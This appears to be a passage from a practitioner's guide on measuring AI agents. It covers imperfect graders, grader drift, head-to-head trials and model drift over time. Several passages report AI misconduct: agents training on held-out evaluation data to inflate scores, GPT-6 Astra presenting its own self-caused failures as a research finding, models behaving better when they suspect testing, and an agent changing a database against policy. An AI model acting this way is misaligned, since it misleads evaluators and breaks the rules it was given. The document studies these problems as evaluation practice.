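Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct work (s = 0.95) and 30% of wrong work (f = 0.30). An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time then scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%. If its true success rate falls to 70%, it scores 75.5%, so a 10-point loss appears as a 6.5-point loss.

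In general, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.65 here. A gate that allows an observed loss of up to 5 points therefore allows a true loss of up to 7.7. The team also needs more trials. If the tasks are independent and each is run once, detecting the fall from 80% to 70% with 80% power takes about 290 trials of each version with a perfect grader and about 620 with this one.

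With these error rates, the measured success rate is too high if the agent's true rate is below 86% and too low if it is above. A perfect agent would score 95%, so the team would keep investigating failures caused by grader errors. This is a particular nuisance in a regression suite, where the agent should pass nearly everything.

If the grader's error rates are the same for both agents, they shrink the difference in scores but cannot reverse it. If the rates differ, the worse agent can score higher. Suppose one agent actually succeeds 60% of the time and another 55%. The grader passes 95% of correct work from both, but it passes 10% of the first agent's wrong work and 30% of the second's. The first agent scores 61% and the second 66%, and running more trials would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

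Error rates can differ in this way whenever one agent tends to make mistakes that the tests do not cover. In METR's study, GPT-5 wrote changes of much lower quality than the Anthropic models, and the benchmark's tests do not check quality. The share of correct work that passes can also differ between agents. Anthropic describes tasks in another METR benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

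### Correcting the score with labelled trials

A team that knows s and f can solve the formula for the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For an observed 75.5%, this gives (0.755 − 0.30)/0.65, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

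To estimate s and f, people label a sample of trials as correct or wrong, and the team checks how many of each the grader passes. Both estimates contain sampling error, which adds to the error in q. If the grader has scored n trials, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

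For the same grader and an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the 95% interval is about 8 points either way if people label 200 random trials and the grader scores 500 others. Having the grader score an unlimited number of trials would narrow the interval only to 6 points either way, because the small labelled sample still limits precision. Even then, reaching 5 points would take about 290 labelled trials. Lee and colleagues give an example in which 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in total, but that interval is unusually short because the corrected success rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it.

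For a single score, the correction may not be worth the trouble. If people judged 250 random trials and the team ignored the grader, the interval would also be about 5 points either way. Lee and colleagues tested seven grading models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and likewise found none accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone.

The correction is more attractive if a team can estimate s and f once and reuse them for later runs. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the agent's success rate has changed, as long as the grader's error rates have not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition by having two grading models mark two small models' answers to exam questions. The test measured s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong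 answers equally often. In mathematics, one grader scored 0.64 on the first model's answers and 0.67 on the second's, close enough to use one estimate for both. In biology, the same grader scored 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's.

When the two figures differ this much, applying one model's error rates to both can make the comparison worse. Fiedler found a case where the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Dividing by s − f magnifies any mistake in the error rates, so the risk is greatest with a poor grader, for which s − f is small. Fiedler recommends labelling some of each model's answers and checking that s − f is similar for both before using shared error rates. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human verdicts on the labelled sample and adjusts them using the grader's scores on the rest. It performed better in Fiedler's simulations,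 but it needs labels for every model.

For a regression test, the team should therefore label some trials from both the old and new versions. This matters most when the change affects how answers look. If a new prompt makes the shop's agent sound more confident, a grader that reads the conversation may pass more of its mistakes.

### Calibrating a model-based grader against people

A team calibrates a language-model grader by having experts grade a sample of trials without seeing the model's verdicts, then revising the grader's instructions where the verdicts differ. The team should then measure the grader's error rates on new trials, since the revised instructions were fitted to the old ones. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality the team cares about, and letting graders answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide. It also advises people to keep reading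 transcripts of failed trials, because the grader may have rejected a valid solution.

Running a model grader twice does not replace checking its verdicts against human labels. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents through 2,160 trials on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A grader built on GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But two people labelled 120 of the trials, and in 11 of those the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, yet the grader passed all 11.

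Im reports errors as shares of all trials. Dividing them by the share of correct or wrong trials gives the rates in the formula. The last column shows how a true 10-point fall in the agent's success rate would appear.

| Grader | Correct work passed (s) | False-pass rate (f) | A 10-point fall appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own code | 80% | 16% | 6.4 points |
| Rule: did the database change when it should, and only then? | 97% | 50% | 4.7 points |
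| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 30% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy document | 100% | 88% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97% | 92% | 0.4 points |

These figures are rough because they come from only 120 labelled trials, but the GPT-4.1-mini grader was clearly close to useless for finding regressions, since it passed almost everything, good or bad. A simple rule that makes no model call did far better, though someone has to record for each task whether the database should change. The rule does not check whether a change had the right content, so it passed half of the wrong work.

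Giving the grader more information did not reliably help. The policy document made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes when given the document, up from five without it, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 trials in which the agent had done everything right.

Missing information can also cause errors. Im tested a checker that reviewed the agent's database changes before they took effect. In one trial, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool's output, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the checker. A team calibrating a grader should check exactly what text the grader receives.

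Human labellers also disagree. The two people who labelled the trials, Im and a colleague, agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. Agreement on policy compliance rose to 74% after a meeting to settle the criteria. When experts disagree this often, a team cannot expect a model's verdicts to match either expert's closely, and it may do better to rewrite the policy as smaller questions with clear answers.

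### When the grading model changes

Providers can update or retire grading models, just as they can agent models. This leads to *grader drift*, a change in scores caused by the grader while the agent stays the same.

On Im's estimates, the GPT-4.1-mini grader would pass about 95% of all the trials and GPT-5.6 Sol about 57%. A team that upgraded its grader from the first to the second would see its agent's score fall 38 points on the same work. A smaller upgrade is more likely to mislead, because the change in score is more plausible. If the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time and the grader's false-pass rate falls from 30% to 10%, the score drops from 82% to 78%, which looks like a small regression in the agent.

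Grader drift can also hide a real decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the new grader has a false-pass rate of 30% instead of 10%, and the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 75% in the same month. The score still rises from 78% to 79%.

To separate the two effects, a team can save the transcripts and final database states of a few hundred trials and grade them again at regular intervals. Only the grader has to run again, not the agent. The saved work never changes, so any lasting shift in its pass rate must come from the grader. A few verdicts will differ by chance, about four in 200 at the 98.2% consistency that Im measured.

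When a team replaces its grader deliberately, it should run both the old and new graders on the same trials. It can then regrade the saved history with the new grader, so that the whole series uses one standard. A series with scores from two graders needs a visible break at the changeover. The team also needs new values of s and f, which it can get by running the new grader on the trials people have already labelled. Fiedler notes that guides for practitioners already recommend this.

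### Tests that the agent recognises

Even a perfect grader judges only what the agent does in the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some models now suspect during a test that they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects this, its score will overstate how well it behaves with customers. Invented names, a nearly empty order database and customers who always state their problem in full could easily reveal that the shop's suite is a test. Basing tasks on real conversations makes this less likely. The shop can also have the same people grade samples of live conversations and test trials on similar requests. A much lower success rate with real customers would be a warning about the suite.

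## Comparing agents head to head: repeated trials of coding agents and a trial on one organisation's own work

A public benchmark shows which agent does best on other people's tasks. To find out which does best on its own tasks, a team has to run its own comparison, usually with few tasks and little money for repeated trials. Two comparisons from autumn 2026 suggest how much a team can learn this way. In one, two researchers gave each of nine agents the same task 52 times. In the other, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work.

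### Nine agents, 52 trials each

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) uses a single machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, based on eight facts such as the airline, the route and the departure time. It can run up to 40 counted experiments to improve the program. The researchers then test the delivered program on a million flights the agent has never seen. They measure AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect program scores 1, and the original program scores 0.7148.

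The researchers tested six harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with several *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. (The paper uses "agent" for the harness alone.) They ran most combinations three times in a first round. They then ran three harnesses that had done well, pi, Hermes and OpenCode, 52 times each with each of three models, which brought the total to 584 trials. The table gives the average score of the trials that followed the task's rules and produced working code.

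| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 | 0.7513 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 | 0.7446 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 | 0.7455 |

The three harnesses rank in opposite orders on GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. A team that chose OpenCode because it did best with GLM-5.3 Flash would have the weakest of the three after switching to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

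The researchers call this pattern exploratory because they noticed it only after seeing the results. None of the gaps behind it is large. OpenCode leads pi by about 2 standard errors on GLM-5.3 Flash, and pi leads OpenCode by 2.4 and 2.6 on the other two models. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the value of a better model depends on the harness. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0152 in pi but only 0.0055 in OpenCode, and those gains differ by 3.3 standard errors.

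Such small differences are hard to detect because trials of the same agent vary so much. For the six agents built on the two Flash models, the median standard deviation between trials was 0.0107, while the best and worst of the six averages were only 0.0095 apart. If a team compared two harnesses on one of those models with three trials each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the usual sample-size formula to the differences they observed to calculate how many trials a team would need for 80% power.

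| Comparison | Observed difference | Trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The upgrade to GLM-5.3 is the easiest of these differences to detect, but a team that ran each model once would see the smaller model win 28% of the time. The harness figures are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gap on each model after seeing the data, and the widest of several gaps is usually partly due to chance. A team planning its own comparison should use the formula with the smallest difference that would change its decision.

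### Keeping the best attempt, or finding the best agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ranking two similar agents took dozens of trials, but choosing a good program from finished ones took very few. With the Flash models, the median score was 0.7412 for one attempt, 0.7493 for the best of three and 0.7548 for the best of ten.

Making several attempts with a weaker model can cost less than making one with a better model. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash gave a median score of 0.7473, almost the same as the 0.7482 from one attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, the three attempts cost about $1.90 in total and the single attempt about $9.50.

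The method works here because the team can tell which attempt is best. It could compare the programs on 100,000 labelled flights, and the ranking on those flights almost perfectly matched the ranking on the million hidden flights. The online shop cannot make three attempts at a live customer's refund and keep the best one, so it needs an agent that does well the first time.

Even so, choosing an agent takes less evidence than proving that it is the better one. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a team that ran pi and OpenCode three times each and chose the one with the higher average would pick the weaker harness about 28% of the time. The weaker harness scores 0.0053 lower on average, which is half the standard deviation between trials. If the two cost the same and are equally convenient, that risk may be acceptable, but three trials each would be a poor basis for telling other teams that pi is better.

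Whatever its purpose, a team should check for broken rules before it looks at the scores. In ten of the 312 trials with the Flash models, the agent broke the rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. In five of them, the agent trained its program on labelled flights that the rules reserved for evaluation. In the other five, the program calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, so each prediction depended on the others. Rejecting all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. It also changed the leader on GLM-5.3 Flash, where Hermes would otherwise have come narrowly ahead of OpenCode.

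The agents' gains also shrank on newer data. The tuning flights and the hidden flights both came from 2006. When the researchers scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the original program fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original. The larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, a difference that would take about 82 trials of each model to detect. The paper does not establish why, but a team choosing an agent still has reason to confirm the result on cases from after the tuning period.

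### A trial on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's trial had more varied tasks but far fewer attempts. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

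Epoch grades the work by hand against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a model's score is the share it meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%. They warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that the report existed and contained findings might well have passed the report.

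In November, Epoch published results for newer versions of both models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

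The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. But models that tie overall can still differ widely in particular kinds of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put the earlier GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index as a whole and three points behind it in software engineering. The index also combines results obtained under different conditions, because Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings and takes other results from leaderboards and the original sources.

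Different tasks can also produce a different winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. If a company's work resembles Epoch's, Epoch's result is more relevant, but neither result can replace a trial on the company's own tasks.

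Epoch's result is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 tasks. Suppose the difference between two models' scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% interval for the average difference would then be about 17 points either way, so a 17-point lead would be only just distinguishable from zero. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would shrink to about 10 points either way and the lead would be clear. Tasks from the same area are probably alike, which would make the real interval wider.

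More attempts at each task would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) ran 640 trials of eight agents on just ten tasks from companies' private code. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, with a success rate of 38.8%. The many trials make that a fairly precise estimate for those ten tasks, but the rate could be quite different on another ten.

Epoch's suite also changes over time. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what AI cannot yet do, but it would bias a head-to-head comparison, because removing a task that one candidate can do and another cannot reduces the first candidate's lead. A team should fix its list of tasks before it sees any results.

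### Equal time, tokens and memory

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their trials of GLM-5.3 only a day after those of GLM-5.3 Flash, but a change at the provider could still have caused part of the apparent gain. They had some evidence against this, because scores did not shift between the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 trials, and they had seen a similar gain in their first round, when they ran both models on the same day. A team can avoid the problem by alternating trials of the candidates, so that any change affects both. The researchers had every machine run every combination in each round so that a fast machine would not favour one of them.

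An agent with a larger budget can try more things. In the flight-delay task, every trial had the same limit on computing time for running code, but agents could choose how much of it to use. Trials that used more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 within each agent. This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the better scores, since an agent may continue because its search is going well. But if one agent had been allowed twice as much time as another, it would have been impossible to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or from the extra time.

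The limits should match the conditions in which the team will use the agent. In simulations on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A 45-minute limit would cut off many of the older model's trials and lower its score, even though its ability had not changed. That result is fair if users will wait no longer than 45 minutes. If the agent will work overnight, the limit should be longer.

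The memory of the test machine can also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same model, harness and tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than when Anthropic strictly enforced the resources the benchmark specifies for each task.

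Infrastructure errors, such as the system stopping a program that briefly used too much memory, caused 5.8% of trials to fail under strict resource limits and 0.5% without limits. Raising the limits to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented such crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the crashes declined, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

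Tight resource limits therefore favour an agent that writes small programs of its own, and generous limits favour one that starts by installing large libraries. Changing only the size of the machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. A team running its own comparison can give every agent the resources it will have in production, and record crashes separately from wrong answers.

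### One harness for all, or the best one for each

If a team tests every model in the same harness, differences in score come from the models, or at least from how well each model works with that harness. OpenAI did this when it compared how often different companies' models caused unwanted outcomes while operating a computer. "For a fair comparison", it used a generic harness without protections that its customers normally have, such as automatic review and a policy on asking for confirmation. The results help compare models, but they don't measure how often customers will have such problems with the finished products.

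Using the same harness for every model can also favour one of them. If Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had used only OpenCode, they would have put GLM-5.3's worth at about a third of what they found with pi. Testing each model in its best harness avoids this, but then it is unclear whether the model or the harness was responsible for a result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the increase cannot be attributed to the models alone.

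A team that can change only the model should therefore test in its own harness, and one buying a finished product should test it as sold. A team that can change either the model or the harness can test every combination, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did. With two models and two harnesses, that takes four sets of trials instead of two, but it will show whether the better model depends on the harness.

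### A prompt written for the current model

The model that a team already uses has an advantage because the team has fitted its prompt to that model. Suppose the online shop has spent a year adding a line to its prompt each time its current model made a mistake. A new model would receive corrections for the old model's mistakes, some of them useless to it and some harmful. Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026, when a length limit that it had written for Opus 4.7 also lowered the scores of Opus 4.6.

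The shop can test a new model twice. The first test uses the old prompt and shows what would happen if the shop changed only the model. Before the second test, the team spends the same number of hours or revisions improving the prompt for each candidate, including the current model, whose prompt might also have room for improvement. The team should do this work on separate practice tasks, because otherwise the candidate that gets the most attention will have a prompt fitted to the test.

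### Grading without knowing whose work it is

Graders who know which company's model produced an answer may grade it more kindly or more harshly. Removing the names, shuffling the answers and having the same people grade all the candidates reduces this bias, but never perfectly, because some models have a recognisable style. A rubric is also safer than asking graders which answer they like better, because they may prefer flattery, as users did in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

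When a language model compares two answers side by side, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers to compare in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and most of its reversals favoured whichever answer came first. Newer models may do better, but a team can easily test its own grader the same way.

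Suppose the grader recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs and picks the first answer in the other 40%. If two candidates are equally good and the shop always puts candidate A first, A will win half of the 60% and all of the 40%, or 70% of pairs. If the shop has each pair graded in both orders and counts it as a tie when the winner changes with the order, neither candidate gains from its position. The number of ties also indicates how often the grader lacked a firm basis for choosing.

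Swapping the order does not help against *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own work. In Epoch's November trial, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the shop is comparing a Claude model with a GPT model, neither should be the grader, and a model closely related to either is also a doubtful choice. Using a third company's model avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but that model may still accept one candidate's mistakes more often than the other's, so people should check some of its verdicts on both.

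### Why the winner's score is too high

The candidate with the highest score is usually one of the better ones, but it has probably also been lucky. Suppose the shop tests six equally good candidates on its 50 tasks, and each has an 80% chance of success on every task. Chance alone will spread their scores around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The highest of six such scores averages about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score around 87%.

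If the shop then uses 87% as the baseline for its regression tests or drift monitoring, the next run will probably show a loss of about 7 points although nothing has changed. With two equal candidates instead of six, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high. The effect is smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest. It is larger if the shop tries many prompts for each candidate and keeps the best one, because each extra prompt is another chance to score high by luck.

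The shop can avoid this by holding back some tasks until it has chosen a winner, then comparing the winner with its current agent on those tasks alone. Rerunning the winner on the original tasks would be less informative, because those tasks may have happened to suit it.

The hidden flights in the flight-delay study served as held-out data. Programs chosen on the labelled flights did as well on the hidden ones as the researchers would have expected, but they scored much lower on the 2007 flights. Holding out a random sample from the same period protects a team from choosing an agent that won by luck, but it cannot show whether the result will hold after customers' requests have changed. The shop should therefore hold back its most recent conversations.

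### Cost, speed and reliability

Two agents with similar scores can have very different costs. In the first round of trials by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the flight-delay task cost an average of $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices, both with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the difference came from prompt caching. The provider served 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but at most 11% of Claude Code's. At pi's caching rate, the task would have cost $0.20 in Claude Code. With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same service, 96% to 97% of Claude Code's input came from the cache, so the problem was not inherent to Claude Code.

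List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a particular agent will cost, and one trial is not enough to find out. Three identical trials of Hermes on DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

A team can weigh cost against quality by including the cost of handling failures. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a person handles each failure at a cost of h, the expected cost per job is c + (1 − p)h. Suppose one candidate for the shop costs $0.10 per conversation and succeeds 85% of the time, while another costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. If an employee can sort out a failed conversation for $8, the first agent costs $1.30 per conversation overall and the second $1.40. At $12 per failure, the first costs $1.90 and the second $1.80. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure, and an unnoticed one, such as a refund sent to the wrong person,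 may cost far more than $12.

Choosing by average success rate can also lead to the wrong agent when customers need consistency. Suppose candidate A has an 80% chance of success at every task, while candidate B always succeeds at 75% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. A has the higher average, but its pass^5 is 33%, compared with 75% for B. B's failures are also predictable, so the shop could send those kinds of requests to a person.

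Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* ranks agents by this stricter standard, counting a business task as solved only if all five runs succeed. Fable 5 solved 57.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%. The shop should decide before the trial which measure matters most and what it requires on the others. For instance, it might choose the agent with the highest pass^3 among those that usually reply within 30 seconds. If it chooses the measure after seeing the results, it can pick one on which its favourite wins.

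### When the result expires

A head-to-head comparison tests particular versions of two agents, and an update to either one can change their ranking. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in Epoch's October round, but less than four weeks later their successors were 17 points apart in its November results. Some of that change may be due to chance or to differences between the rounds. Still, a team that had chosen the cheaper agent because of the October tie would have had good reason to reconsider that choice.

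Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend testing again when the harness, the provider's service, the caching or the price changes, as well as when the model does. A new price alone can reverse a decision based on cost per job, but the team can recalculate that cost without running new trials. After a change to a model or harness, the team needs new trials of both candidates.

Repeating a head-to-head comparison takes much less work if the team has kept the tasks, the starting state of each environment, the grader's version, the resource limits and the result of every trial. The team should also keep the runner-up's prompt and configuration in working order, so that it has a tested alternative if the winner's provider retires the model or raises its price.

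## Re-running a fixed test over time: GPT-4 in 2023 and a daily tracker of Claude Code

When the score in a drift check moves, the team has to decide whether the agent really changed and whether the change matters. The best-known early study compared GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found differences far too large to be chance, but researchers disagreed about what they meant. A public tracker that tested Claude Code every day in January 2026 reported a fall so small that the choice of statistical method determines whether one concludes that the agent really changed.

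### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI offered snapshots of GPT-4 from both March and June 2023 through its API. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the two snapshots on the same questions, and does the same for two snapshots of the older GPT-3.5. A team whose code asked for GPT-4 by its general name would have switched versions without changing anything itself. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

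| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Easy programming problems, with the model's output submitted unchanged (50 problems) | 52% accepted | 10% accepted |
| The same output with everything except the code removed | 52% accepted | 70% accepted |
| Questions that require searching several Wikipedia passages | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
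| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |

The prime test asked, for example, whether 17077 is a prime number, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. The March version of GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters. The June version wrote about four, just the answer, and called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were composite, so it scored about 50%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% between the two versions.

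With 1,000 numbers, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain a fall of 33 points. For smaller changes, it helps to know how often one version's answers change when the test is repeated. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Repeating the survey changed 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's, but 27% of the answers changed between the two versions.

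Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of check a *null test*. Kaplan argues that a drift study should also state the smallest change it could have detected, because without it nobody can interpret a finding of "no change". The GPT-4 study is incomplete by that standard, though its largest effects are not in doubt.

### Ability or behaviour

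The first version of the study tested 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". When every number tested is prime, that change in guessing looks like a large loss of mathematical skill. They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

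Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and the March version still scored 33 points higher. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any composite with a factor below 30 so that a model could not take shortcuts, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 did in March.

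That doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. But for 19997, the model listed every factor it needed to try and then rejected them all without showing a single division. It also labelled 4323 prime, although 4323 is three times 1441. The March version's score of 84% is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes, so the later fall is weak evidence that GPT-4 lost that ability.

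The programming result has a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks around the code, which display it neatly on a web page but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, up from 52% for the earlier version. With only 50 problems, that improvement could be partly luck. Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection was that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code was correct.

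Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, which is what it does with a particular prompt. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that a company never repeats it for the same model. Companies fine-tune their models much more often, and this mainly changes behaviour. A lower score on one prompt shows that behaviour has changed. To show that a capability is gone, a tester would have to try other prompts and find that they fail too. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining.

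For a deployed agent, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The Wikipedia questions in the table went to an agent whose harness could parse the model's replies only if they followed a set format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 correctly identified two politicians as Democrats, but the harness reported an error because the answer was in the wrong format. Similarly, if the online shop's model began writing "order no. 5512" where the refund tool expects "5512", customers would not get their refunds, even if the model interpreted their requests correctly.

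The distinction matters more when the team chooses a repair. A change in format may need only a new line in the prompt or code that accepts more formats, while a lost ability usually requires changing models. The team can tell which has happened by grading each trial twice, once on the raw output and once after cleaning up the format, and by rerunning some of the failures with a reworded prompt. Scoring the shop's refund and refusal tasks separately would also show whether the model has merely become more likely to refuse.

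A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it about other subjects, such as whether it would accept being shut down. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, and a provider's update may behave differently. Still, a team that sometimes lowers the reasoning effort to save money should monitor the agent at that setting too.

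### One model name, two months apart

A retest in 2025 found an even larger change, this time under a single model name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who are developing delusions or conspiracy theories. A second language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes the building's elevators are responding to them, and wants a plan for using this state. GPT-5 scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

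In August 2025, the model that OpenAI's API supplied as "gpt-5-chat-latest" scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. By early October, the model supplied under the same name scored higher for helpful behaviour than for harmful behaviour. Human graders put the helpful score for the October conversations at about 2.6 times the harmful score.

The August results came from an earlier benchmark project, so a difference in procedure could have caused the reversal. But the researchers also compared ChatGPT-4o across the same two dates, and its scores stayed roughly the same. If the procedure or the grader had changed, ChatGPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too. This is a good reason to run a second model alongside the one being monitored. An open-weight model on the team's own hardware is suitable because no provider can update it. If both models' scores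 fall on the same day, the team should first look for a fault in its test machines or grader.

According to OpenAI's documentation, "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so it is a floating alias and changes are to be expected. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" when the deployed model can change the next day. That goes too far for businesses, which can often pin a version and retest before they switch, but it is fairer for people who use ChatGPT itself, since they cannot pin a version.

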